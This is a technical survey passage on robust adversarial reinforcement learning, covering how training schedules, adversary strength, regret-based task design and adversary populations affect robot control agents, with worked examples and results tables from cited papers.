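### A task that keeps changing

In RARL the agent's environment changes every round, because the adversary is part of it. An update that helped against the last adversary may therefore hurt against the next one.

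The changes also make old data less useful. Many modern algorithms are off-policy, meaning they store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. But a stored step records what happened with an earlier adversary. RARL avoids this by collecting new episodes for every update, which takes a lot of simulation. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, note that alternating roughly doubles that amount, because the agent and the adversary each need their own data. In their comparison, one standard algorithm took 5 million steps on HalfCheetah without an adversary and 10 million with one.

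Longer phases keep the task constant for longer, but they also bring each learner closer to a best response to an opponent that is about to change.

### Going round in circles

A simple game shows how two learners can both improve at every step and still get no closer to equilibrium. The agent chooses x, how far a robot leans to the north, and the adversary chooses y, the strength of the wind from the north. Negative values mean south. The agent is rewarded for leaning into the wind, so its reward is xy and the adversary's is −xy. The equilibrium is x = 0, y = 0, because an upright robot earns zero in any wind and no lean earns more than zero in calm air.

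The slope of xy is y in the direction of x, and x in the direction of y. If both sides take a gradient step of size η at the same time, then

x(n+1) = x(n) + ηy(n) and y(n+1) = y(n) − ηx(n).

Squaring and adding gives the new squared distance from the equilibrium:

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = x² + 2ηxy + η²y² + y² − 2ηxy + η²x² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step. After 100 steps it is 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70 times as large, so the distance is about 1.64 times as large. The pair also turns by 5.7 degrees per step, completing a circle in about 63 steps. The robot leans north, the wind shifts to the south, the robot follows, and each swing is larger than the last. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it: with η = 0.01, the distance grows by 3% per circle instead of 37%.

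RARL's learners take turns, which changes the result. If the adversary responds to the agent's new position, so that y(n+1) = y(n) − ηx(n+1), the quantity x² + y² + ηxy stays constant. The pair then keeps moving around an ellipse, neither diverging nor reaching the equilibrium.

Long phases make the swings abrupt. Suppose x and y must lie between −1 and 1 and each side trains until it reaches its best response. The agent moves to x = 1, the adversary to y = −1, the agent to x = −1, the adversary to y = 1, and so on. The agent's return is 1 after each of its own phases and −1 after each of the adversary's. Whenever training stops, the robot is leaning fully to one side, and a new adversary can reduce its return to −1. Its average position over the cycle is the equilibrium, which is one reason to train against a population of opponents instead of only the latest.

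### When nothing the agent does matters

Policy-gradient algorithms make an action more likely in proportion to how much return it brings. For a single decision, where action a brings return G(a), the update follows

Σ π(a) · ∇log π(a) · G(a), summed over a.

If every action brings the same return c, the policy gradient equals c times the gradient of Σ π(a). That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and the agent has no direction in which to improve.

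Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, when they trained a car to merge onto a highway. The adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove, and it was updated three times for each update to the agent. After about 20 rounds, it had learned to block the main lane before the agent's car could enter. The agent's score fell to the lowest possible value and stayed there for the rest of training, even though it was measured with no adversary present.

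In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out that in systems that are hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller. The agent's experience then comes mostly from failures. A walking robot, for example, may spend most of its training fallen over and get little practice at walking.

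### Instability in a system with one variable

Neural networks make it hard to tell which of these problems has ruined a run. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, therefore studied RARL on the linear-quadratic problem, a standard model in control theory. The state x changes by

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Cw(t),

where u is the agent's action and w is the adversary's disturbance. The agent tries to minimise, and the adversary to maximise, the sum over time of

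Qx² + Rᵤu² − R_w w².

The objective penalizes the agent for the state's distance from zero and for the agent's effort, and its last term penalizes the adversary for its own effort. The agent plays u = −Kx and the adversary plays w = −Lx, so each step multiplies the state by A − BK − CL. The state shrinks to zero only if this multiplier is between −1 and 1. Zhang and colleagues used exact gradients, so sampling noise can't explain the instability.

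In the paper's main example, A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = Rᵤ = 1 and R_w = 2.0736, so the multiplier is 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. Training started from K = −4.6 and L = 0, where the multiplier is a safe 0.63. But with the agent frozen there, L kept rising as the adversary trained. The total cost grows without limit as L approaches about 2.47, where the multiplier reaches 1, so the adversary always gains by raising L further. Past that point the state grows for ever, the total cost is no longer finite, and learning can't continue.

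A starting policy that is stable on its own is therefore not enough. It also has to damp disturbances strongly enough for the adversary's best response to exist. Zhang and colleagues call this the robust stability condition and show that it is equivalent to a limit on the H∞ norm, a measure from control theory of how much a system can amplify a disturbance. With one variable, it comes down to

|C| · √((Q + RᵤK²)/R_w) < 1 − |A − BK|.

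At K = −4.6, the left side is 0.49 and the right side is 0.37, so the condition fails. At the equilibrium, K ≈ −5.50, the two sides are 0.58 and 0.77, so it holds. Without an adversary, any K between −8.22 and −3.78 keeps the system stable, but only values between about −6.66 and −4.95 meet the stronger condition.

Even from a good start, training can become unstable if each side trains for too long before the other responds. From K = −6.6, which meets the condition, the adversary converged to L = −2.56. The agent's next phase then made the system unstable, however small the training steps. This happens because the penalty on the adversary's effort is subtracted from the agent's cost. With L frozen, the cost per time step becomes (1 + K² − 13.6)x². This is negative when K lies between −3.55 and 3.55, so the agent can lower its total cost without limit by keeping the state large. RARL's robot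 experiments limited the adversary's force instead of penalising it, so this failure may not apply to them.

Zhang and colleagues restored convergence by changing both the update schedule and the initial policy. The agent takes one small step, the adversary trains until it reaches its best response, and the cycle repeats. If the initial policy meets the robust stability condition and the steps are small enough, they prove that every later policy meets it too and that the agent converges to the equilibrium. In simulations that started from such a policy, updating the two sides one step each, in turn or simultaneously, usually also worked. Some schedules with several adversary updates per agent update still failed.

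They also found a way to repair a bad initial policy. Starting from K = −4.6, they adjusted K in small steps to lower the H∞ norm until the policy met the condition. One-for-one updates then reached the equilibrium. The repair requires calculating or measuring the norm, which is much easier for a linear system than for a neural network controlling a robot.

### Updates that anticipate the adversary

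The schedule also affects which game the learners are solving. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), training is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds, if the adversary converges before each agent update. If both sides learn at the same rate, they play a simultaneous game, which has a different solution. Huang and colleagues argue that the Stackelberg version fits deployment better, because the designer chooses a policy before it is exposed to whatever conditions arise.

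Training the adversary to convergence every time is slow, so they give the agent an update that anticipates the response. If r(x) is the adversary's best response to x, the agent follows the total derivative

df/dx = ∂f/∂x + (dr/dx) · (∂f/∂y).

An ordinary gradient step uses only the first term and omits the second, which accounts for how a change in the agent's policy will change the adversary's behaviour.

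In the wind game, suppose the adversary receives a penalty of y²/2 for blowing, so its best response is y = −x. The agent's ordinary gradient is y, but its total derivative, which accounts for the adversary's response, is y − x. The extra −x pulls the robot upright. With a step size of 0.1, updates that use the total derivative shrink the squared distance from the equilibrium by 18% per step. Ordinary updates shrink it by about 9% per step on average, though without the penalty they would increase it.

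Huang and colleagues changed the adversary's goal as well. They trained a second agent, the oracle, to do as well as it could under the adversary's current disturbances. The adversary's reward was

α × (−agent's return) + (1 − α) × (oracle's return).

At α = 0.5 the adversary maximises the gap between the two returns. If it blocks the road completely, the oracle fails too and the gap is small, so the adversary does better by creating situations that are difficult but solvable.

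With this method, the merging car learned to enter the middle lane and move straight on to the far one. It scored higher and more consistently than cars trained without an adversary or with the original zero-sum one. That comparison changed both the goal and the update rule, but a second experiment tested them separately. Huang and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander whose commands arrived late, and compared three update rules over five runs each with α fixed at 0.5. Anticipating the adversary made training steadier and the results less variable than one-for-one updates or three adversary updates per agent update. The goal also mattered, as landers were robust with α at 0.4 or 0.5, overly cautious at 0.6 or 1, and not robust at 0.

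The tests used preset levels of aggression and constant delays rather than a new adversary trained against the finished agents, so the results don't show how exploitable the agents were. The anticipating update also takes a lot of computation because it needs second derivatives. *MAGICS* (2024), a later Stackelberg method for robot safety, reduces the computation with approximations, but one version still needs about 5.5 times as much per step as an ordinary update. *MAGICS* is also guaranteed to converge only when training starts near a solution.

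### Mixing in undisturbed experience

A remedy that takes less computation is to let the agent learn partly from episodes or steps without an attack. Nakanishi and colleagues studied adversaries that alter a robot's observations within a small range. As a baseline, they alternately trained an adversary and an agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used off-policy algorithm. The agent became too pessimistic to learn well, especially on the four-legged Ant, when the adversary altered all of its training data, and too optimistic when the adversary altered none. They chose to have the adversary alter half of the data.

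The right share of disturbed data depends on the robot and the kind of disturbance. When Nakanishi and colleagues used their VALT-SOFT method, HalfCheetah could learn entirely from attacked data, but Ant's training failed unless about half the data was clean. Their VALT-EPS method replaces the adversary with random noise during data collection, and Ant did better with this method when all of its observations were noisy. They suggest that random noise doesn't make the agent too pessimistic.

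Neither VALT method trains its adversary through separate trial and error. Both look for harmful observations using the agent's own estimates of future return. VALT-SOFT, for instance, favours a false observation s̃ in proportion to

exp(−V(s, s̃)/α),

where V is the return the agent can expect if it sees s̃ when the true state is s. The driving method ADV-0 chose harmful paths with a similar formula. The adversary here needs no simulation of its own.

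The table shows each method's lowest average return under a range of attacks, including attackers trained against the finished agent. Nakanishi and colleagues trained eight agents per method and tested the median one.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAC | −51 | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 |
| Smoothness penalty | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 |
| Alternating adversary | 1,823 | 3,198 | 1,343 | −354 |
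| VALT-EPS | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 |

The smoothness penalty discourages the agent from changing its action when its observation shifts slightly. On three of the four robots, this penalty worked better than training against the alternating adversary, which used at least four times as much simulation. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that the alternating method did worse because its two learners are hard to balance. Robust training still lowered performance without attacks on HalfCheetah, where standard SAC scored 10,985 and the two VALT agents about 6,000. On Ant, VALT-SOFT scored slightly higher than standard SAC even without attacks.

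Nakanishi and colleagues also adapted an earlier method, WocaR, which learns a separate estimate of the worst-case return. Training went well at first, then deteriorated on all four robots as the researchers widened the range of attacks. They attribute this to the adversary being absent when the policy updated, so that the policy never learned how to act under attack and the worst-case estimates kept falling.

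*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) also mixes clean and attacked observations, but computes the attacks against a frozen earlier policy so the attacks don't change as the agent learns. It keeps the version of the agent that scores best on a separate set of attacked tests, instead of the one with the highest clean reward. The final version may not be the best if training oscillates.

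### Easing off before the agent falls

RACER, a method from September 2026, makes the adversary hold back when the robot is already in trouble. As *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* describes it, the adversary's reward is

−(agent's reward + R(s)),

where R(s) is a risk score. It is zero in safe states and rises when, for example, the robot's torso drops below a set height. The adversary therefore gains less by knocking the robot down and keeping it there. In a running task, easing the attacks in risky states gave higher and steadier returns than ignoring the risk, while intensifying them gave the worst results.

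SAC trains two networks, called critics, to estimate the return from each action. It learns from the lower estimate because a single critic tends to overestimate. Under attack, the two estimates differ more, and the lower one can be much too low. If an action is worth 80 and the critics estimate 60 and 100, the agent learns from 60. RACER therefore also penalises large differences between the two estimates.

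These additions build on QARL, the method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023). QARL rewards both learners for keeping some randomness in their actions and gradually makes the adversary less random.

These are the mean returns against an adversary newly trained for each finished agent, over five training runs, with standard deviations.

| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
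|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper, standing | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah, running | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole, balancing | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest mean on every task, but five runs are too few to be confident in the differences. Its largest lead over QARL, 46 points on Walker, has a standard error of about 30, and none of its leads over either method reaches two standard errors. The evidence for the critic penalty is also inconsistent. In tests under altered physics, a penalty weight of 0.001 gave lower average returns than no penalty on all four tasks, while weights of 0.0001 and 0.01 both gave higher returns. Random variation between runs is a more likely explanation than a real effect that disappears only at the middle weight.

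### Settling in the wrong place

Training can also converge to a poor policy. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* compares ordinary training with training against the strongest adversary that can alter observations. In theory, the same policy is best for both, as long as the adversary can't make an observation look like a state that calls for a different action. In practice, training against this adversary cut the returns earned without attacks by 32% to 72%.

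The proposed explanation is that a strong adversary can trap training at a poor policy. Training raises return in small steps and stops at any policy that no small change improves. A strong adversary sharply lowers the return of fragile policies but hardly affects robust ones. Fragile policies that lie between two robust ones then have lower return than either, so the agent may be unable to move from a poor robust policy to a better one without first getting worse. In an example with two states and two actions, training got stuck at a poor solution from about a third of starting policies.

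BARPO addresses this by changing the adversary's goal to finding the observation that most changes the agent's action probabilities, whether or not that change lowers the return. This still exposes policies that react strongly to small errors, but it distorts the problem less. BARPO also adds the ordinary objective, computed without disturbances, to the agent's training.

The table shows returns without attacks, followed by the lowest average return under six kinds of attack. Two of the six train a new attacker against the finished agent. Each entry comes from the median of 17 trained agents.

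| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Strongest adversary | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Strongest adversary plus ordinary objective | 3,699 / 1,130 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 5,390 / 1,185 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

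Adding the ordinary objective is enough to recover most or all of the lost nominal performance, much as clean data helped in Nakanishi and colleagues' experiments. BARPO's different adversary has more effect on worst-case performance, which it roughly triples on HalfCheetah and more than doubles on Ant.

These results support the claim that training had been getting stuck. On every robot, BARPO beats training against the strongest adversary on both measures, so robustness did not require such low returns. The results don't establish that valleys between policies caused training to get stuck, because the direct evidence for those valleys comes from the two-state example. The two objectives agree in theory but may not agree on the robots. The experiments let the adversary shift observations by a set amount for each robot, and some of those shifts may hide differences that matter for choosing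 the right action.

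## How strong should the adversary be?

Training won't make an agent robust if the adversary is too weak to challenge it or so strong that it can't learn. The right strength can also change from moment to moment. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. On open ground, an adversary can hide nearly everything the agent observes and the agent can still recover, because neighbouring positions lead to similar outcomes. On the bridge, the same disturbance makes crossing practically impossible, however long the agent trains.

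What the agent should learn depends on whether there is another way across. If a detour reduces the agent's reward only slightly, strong attacks near the bridge are useful because they teach the agent to take the detour. If the bridge is the only route, attacks there have to be weak enough that crossing is still possible.

### Limiting the loss instead of the disturbance

Schott and colleagues therefore limit how much return an attack may put out of reach. For an action a in state s, let Q_none be the best return any policy could go on to earn without attacks, Q_worst the best it could earn under the most harmful attack in the allowed range, and Q_attack the best it could earn under the attack in question. The attack is α-reward-preserving if, for every state and action,

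Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α(Q_none − Q_worst).

If the best possible return is 100 without attacks and 20 under the worst attack, α = 0.6 means that an attack must keep the best possible return at 68 or higher. A large disturbance may meet this condition on open ground, but only a small one will on the bridge. At α = 0 the adversary can use its whole allowed range, and at α = 1 it can't lower the best possible return.

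The choice of α also determines how cautious the agent becomes. Suppose the bridge earns 100 without attacks and 0 under the worst attack, while the detour earns 80 and 60 respectively. If attacks always reach the limit exactly, which isn't always possible, the bridge is worth 100α and the detour 60 + 20α, so the agent should take the bridge only if α is above 0.75. In a small grid world, an agent that planned for the worst case over a large allowed range avoided the path to the goal, but with α = 0.3 it reached the goal.

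For larger tasks, Schott and colleagues split each attack into a direction and a magnitude. The agent sees x + ηA instead of the true observation x, where the unit vector A is the direction and η is the magnitude. They compute A with an existing technique that uses the gradients of the agent's networks to find the change in x that leads to the most harmful action.

To set the attack's magnitude, the program uses a separate network, the critic, which estimates the return from the current state if the attack has magnitude η now and reward-preserving attacks follow. The program tries 40 magnitudes and finds the largest one, η*, that keeps this estimate above the threshold. It then draws the actual magnitude from an exponential distribution, with 99% of draws below η*. The average draw is about a fifth of η*, so most attacks are much weaker than the limit allows.

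The definition relies on the best possible policy's return under attack, which nobody knows, so in this practical version the critic estimates returns for a slightly older copy of the agent. Attacks are therefore weak wherever the agent is currently fragile, even if a better policy could withstand stronger ones, and they can grow as the agent improves. The critic also has to keep learning, because otherwise its estimates become wrong as the agent reaches new states, and the attacks can shrink to nothing or jump to the maximum.

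### Constant, random and adapted strength

Schott and colleagues compared three ways of setting the attack magnitude on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot: keeping it constant, drawing it uniformly from a range, or adapting it to the state. They trained an agent for 20 million steps without attacks, then fine-tuned copies of it for 30 million steps with attacks. They used the same technique to choose the attack direction each time.

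Agents trained at a constant magnitude were robust mainly at that magnitude and did poorly against much weaker or stronger attacks. Agents trained with uniformly sampled magnitudes were robust over a broader range. Adapting the magnitude with α = 0.6 gave higher returns than either alternative at every strength in the main test, and also without attacks. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 all worked well. Further tests added two other ways of choosing the direction. In these tests, agents trained for one strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength, but worse without attacks or under stronger ones.

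The evidence comes from one robot, with three training runs per setting and attacks on observations only. All the agents could already run well before the attacks began, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works for agents trained from scratch. Schott and colleagues also searched over three settings for their method and only one for uniform sampling, which may have favoured their method.

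The adapted magnitudes also differ from the uniform ones in their distribution, with many small attacks and a few large ones. Drawing magnitudes from that distribution regardless of the state would show how much the adaptation itself contributes. The result doesn't support adversaries that simply minimise return either. This adversary picks a harmful direction but has to stop at a set loss, and the comparison didn't include a trained adversary without that limit.

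### Rewarding the adversary only for avoidable failures

Another way to restrain an adversary is to change its reward to the agent's regret, which is the best return any policy could earn on a task minus the return the agent earns. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the exit of a maze and 0 otherwise, and has a 20% chance of solving a difficult maze. If some other policy would always solve that maze, the agent's expected regret is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

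| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Adversary's reward for minimising return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises the agent's return does best by walling off the maze's exit, which teaches the agent nothing. If the adversary maximises regret instead, it does best with a difficult but solvable maze, because regret is zero when no policy could have succeeded.

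*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduces PAIRED, a training method based on this idea. The best possible return is usually unknown, so PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, and uses its return as a substitute. In each round, the adversary builds a task and both agents attempt it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the agent's average return. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the agent learns to lower it. The oracle in Huang and colleagues' highway-merging experiment had much the same role as the antagonist.

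If faster solutions earn more reward, regret tends to be highest on the easiest task that the agent still fails, because the antagonist finishes that task soonest. Once the agent has learned it, the adversary has to find a harder one. The difficulty should therefore rise with the agent's ability, without the designer having to set a schedule.

Minimising regret can also select a different policy from maximising the worst-case return. In the earlier wind example, the best possible returns in calm, moderate and harsh wind are 10, 7 and 3. The largest regret is 8 for the fast policy (in harsh wind), 5 for the cautious policy (in calm wind) and 3 for the balanced policy. Minimising the largest regret therefore selects the balanced policy, while maximising the worst-case return selects the cautious one. Harsh wind matters less under regret because even the best possible return in it is low.

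Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent minimizes its maximum regret if training ends in an equilibrium where the adversary and antagonist jointly play a best response, but they don't prove that training reaches such an equilibrium.

PAIRED was tested on a grid where the adversary placed the agent, the goal and the obstacles, and the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. The table shows how often agents solved two difficult hand-designed mazes, with ten attempts by each of five trained agents.

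| Training | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random layouts | 0% | 0% |
| Return-minimising adversary | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

Randomly placed blocks rarely form long corridors, so random training gave the agents little practice at following them. The return-minimising adversary was not rewarded for building mazes the agent could learn from. The methods differed much less on the easiest test layouts.

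In a second experiment, the adversary twisted the joints of a hopping robot. The adversary's maximum force rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over the first 300 rounds. At full strength, the return-minimising adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary had the same maximum force but kept the task solvable, and its agent performed better when mass and friction changed.

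### When random sampling is a stronger baseline

Most later methods still use regret to choose tasks but no longer train a network to build them from scratch. Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates random tasks, estimates the agent's regret on each, and trains the agent more often on those with high estimates. ACCEL also makes small edits to high-regret tasks. *TRACED* (2025) describes further variants, including one that also rewards novelty and one that generates tasks with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators.

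Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024) reimplemented the main methods in *JaxUED* and found that random sampling was competitive with them on mazes. Over ten training runs, PLR and ACCEL each solved an average of 72% of test mazes, random sampling 69%, a version of PLR that trains only on replayed tasks 66%, and PAIRED 61%. Earlier software had given similar results for ACCEL but only 55% to 62% for random sampling, so the gap narrowed mainly because random sampling improved. One likely reason is that the new code keeps data from episodes that are unfinished when a batch ends.

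PAIRED and ACCEL also used more simulation than random sampling in that comparison. When training mazes had at most 25 walls, random sampling did best, solving 54%. The two versions of PLR solved 47% and 46%, and PAIRED solved 17%.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, traced the weak results to poor estimates of regret. In a robot navigation task, they checked two common estimates on 2,500 layouts, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. One estimate rose slightly with the success rate, although true regret should fall as the agent succeeds more often. The other was noisy and often gave high scores to layouts the agent had already mastered. They didn't check PAIRED's estimate, which uses the antagonist.

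Regret itself worked well when it could be measured. On a solvable layout, the agent's regret is close to 1 − p, where p is its success rate. Training on solvable layouts with high 1 − p gave strong results. The same score did poorly when unsolvable layouts could also be selected, because it favoured them.

Rutherford and colleagues therefore proposed scoring tasks by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. They call this score learnability. It is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and zero for tasks it always or never solves. Their method tries thousands of random tasks, keeps the most learnable, and mixes them with fresh random ones. It beat random sampling and the regret-based methods they tested in all four experiments. In single-robot navigation, all methods had similar average success, but theirs did better in the hardest layouts.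 With several robots, the regret-based methods did no better than random sampling.

Learnability in this form only suits tasks with a clear success or failure. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since adopted learnability. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) instead proposes a better estimate of regret, which improved all the regret-based methods in its experiments.

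*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) points out that some regret is unavoidable, a problem that a better estimate doesn't solve. Suppose an agent must choose between two identical doors, and only one leads to the exit. Its regret is 0.5 however much it trains, because a policy made for that layout would know which door to open. If the agent's regret is lower everywhere else, the adversary keeps choosing the doors and learning stalls, even though the agent could still improve on other tasks. The paper's method, ReMiDi, lets the agent keep learning after this point.

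*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, with five training runs each. The table shows the percentage of successful test episodes for two of the robots, Go1 and Barkour. Mild terrain is random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, and new terrain consists of stairs, slopes, trenches and other structured layouts that no method used in training.

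| Training terrain | Go1, mild | Go1, new | Barkour, mild | Barkour, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full difficulty | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Random, easy | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Random, mixed difficulty | 61.2 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 34.2 |
| Stepwise difficulty | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 |
| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

With no adversary, cutting the difficulty of the random training terrain to a tenth raised Go1's success on mild terrain from 35% to 62%. The full range was too hard for these robots. On random terrain at full difficulty, even the best method succeeded 19% of the time with Go1 and at most 5% with Barkour. Mild tests favor agents trained on easy terrain, but training on random terrain at full difficulty wasn't among the best methods on full-difficulty terrain either, for any of the five robots.

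The stepwise method makes a piece of terrain harder when at least half the robots on it succeed, and easier when they fall well short of the distance they should have covered. It was among the best methods in 13 of 20 combinations of robot and test, and ACCEL in 11. PAIRED was among the best in only one, and that was with a robot on which all 14 methods scored within four points of each other.

PAIRED beat full-difficulty random sampling on new terrain for both robots in the table. But training on easy random terrain worked at least as well as PAIRED and took little more than half the computing time. Success with Go1 and Barkour was still rising when training ended, so longer runs could change the ranking.

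### Keeping the worst case but excluding impossible tasks

Regret gives little weight to conditions in which every policy does badly, which may be the ones a designer worries about most. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) keeps the worst-case objective but excludes settings that are too hard. A setting is feasible if some policy can earn at least λ in it, a threshold the designer chooses. The paper's method, FARR, rewards the adversary for lowering the agent's return but heavily penalizes it for choosing an infeasible setting, so the adversary does best by finding the hardest setting that is still feasible.

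In the wind example, if λ is 3 or less, harsh wind is feasible and the cautious policy is best. At λ = 5, only calm and moderate wind remain feasible, and the balanced policy has the best worst-case return. The designer now has to specify what return a good policy should be able to earn, rather than exactly which winds to allow.

Lanier and colleagues first tested FARR on a small platform surrounded by lava. The agent has up to 20 steps to find a hidden goal. It loses 1 point per step and 15 if it steps into the lava. The adversary can place the goal on the platform or in the lava. With λ = −10, only goals on the platform are feasible.

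The return-minimising adversary always put the goal in the lava. The agent learned to jump into it at once, since searching for 20 steps without success would have earned a lower return. Random placement had the same effect because most of the possible positions were in the lava. The regret-maximising adversary chose mostly platform goals but still put some in the lava. An impossible task has zero regret only if every policy earns the same return on it, and here a quick jump earns more than a long search. FARR gave the best worst-case return over the platform goals.

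They then tested three simulated robots, each with three values of λ. The adversary controlled the distribution of random sideways forces on the robot's body. FARR achieved high worst-case returns over the feasible settings in all nine combinations, while the return-minimising adversary chose forces that prevented learning. Random sampling and regret worked well in some combinations but left exploitable weaknesses in others.

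FARR was the only method that used λ, which also determined the test settings, so it had an advantage in these tests. It also needs a lot of computation, because judging whether a setting is feasible means training a separate agent on it. The adversary finds new settings by random search, which would become impractical with many parameters.

### Making the adversary stronger over time

A designer can also begin with an adversary that acts almost at random. In QARL, the method from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, the adversary chooses its actions with the same kind of formula that the driving method ADV-0 uses to choose paths. When the formula's temperature, τ, is high, the adversary's choices are almost random, and when τ is low, it nearly always picks the most harmful action. In game theory, this kind of imperfect choice is an example of bounded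 rationality.

QARL starts with a high temperature and lowers it in small steps, but only while the agent's expected return stays above a set threshold. The paper compares QARL with methods that instead limit the adversary's force and raise that limit during training. The table shows average changes over 15 simulated tasks, relative to training without an adversary.

| Training | Performance | Robustness |
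|---|---|---|
| Full-strength adversary (RARL) | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Force rises on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force rises as the agent improves | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| Aim improves as the agent improves (QARL) | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Robustness here means the return when conditions such as mass and friction change and no adversary is present. Performance seems to mean the return against a new adversary trained for each finished agent, although the text also describes the other methods' losses as nominal.

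The last two rows use the same kind of automatic schedule, so the benefit didn't come only from starting gently. One possible explanation is that a random adversary at full force exposes the agent to large disturbances from the start, without concentrating on its weaknesses. In a separate task, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze in a side wind. The QARL agent learned to brace itself with one leg and withstood four times the training wind, while the RARL agent settled on a policy that failed.

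In the RACER experiments, QARL's advantage over RARL was much smaller against the newly trained adversaries. These experiments used fewer tasks and training runs, and their results don't contradict QARL's larger gain under changed physics.

Designers can also vary how often the adversary acts. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) compares a constant probability of disturbance with one that rises steadily and one that adjusts to the agent's performance. The steady rise lowered performance in undisturbed conditions because the agent overfitted to noisy ones. With the adjusted probability, the undisturbed score rose from 89.0 to 93.0 on HalfCheetah and from 124.8 to 130.8 on Ant, but fell from 100.2 to 97.5 on Hopper. Robustness to attacks was similar.

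## Is one adaptive adversary enough, or is a population needed?

An adversary of the right strength can still leave an agent unprepared if it always attacks in the same way. Vinitsky and colleagues argue that this often happens when an agent trains against a single adversary. They propose training several adversaries at once and having the agent face a different one in each episode.

### Why one wind is not enough

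Some invented numbers show what goes wrong in their example of a robot walking east in a wind from the north or the south. Let x be how far the robot leans to the north, from −1 to 1, and let w be the wind for the whole episode, 1 from the north or −1 from the south. Suppose the return is

1 − (x − w)².

The robot earns 1 if it leans fully into the wind and −3 if it leans fully the wrong way. An adversary that always blows from the north teaches it to choose x = 1, and a new adversary can then reduce its return to −3 by blowing from the south. If the first adversary keeps learning, it and the robot will cycle between directions, because no single wind and single lean are best responses to each other.

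The equilibrium needs a mixed strategy. If the adversary blows from each side in half of the episodes, the robot's average return is

½[1 − (x − 1)²] + ½[1 − (x + 1)²] = −x²,

which is highest at x = 0. An upright robot earns 0 whichever way the wind blows.

The usual neural-network adversary can't play this mixture, because it either always applies the same force in a given state or adds fresh noise at every step. In a population, one member can apply a north wind for a whole episode and another a south wind.

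The size of the population matters if every member is equally likely to appear. With an odd number n of adversaries, split between the two sides as evenly as possible, the robot's best lean is 1/n towards the majority. Its return in the other wind is then 1 − (1 + 1/n)², which is −3 with one adversary, −0.78 with three, −0.44 with five and −0.19 with eleven, so the first few additions help most. Two adversaries would be enough if they chose opposite sides.

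One adversary can also be enough if it can base its actions on what the agent is doing. In Spooner and Savani's market, the adversary saw the market maker's inventory and moved the price against it, so a single deterministic rule prepared the market maker for both rising and falling prices. A population should help more when the disturbance has to persist however the agent responds.

### Swapping adversaries between training runs

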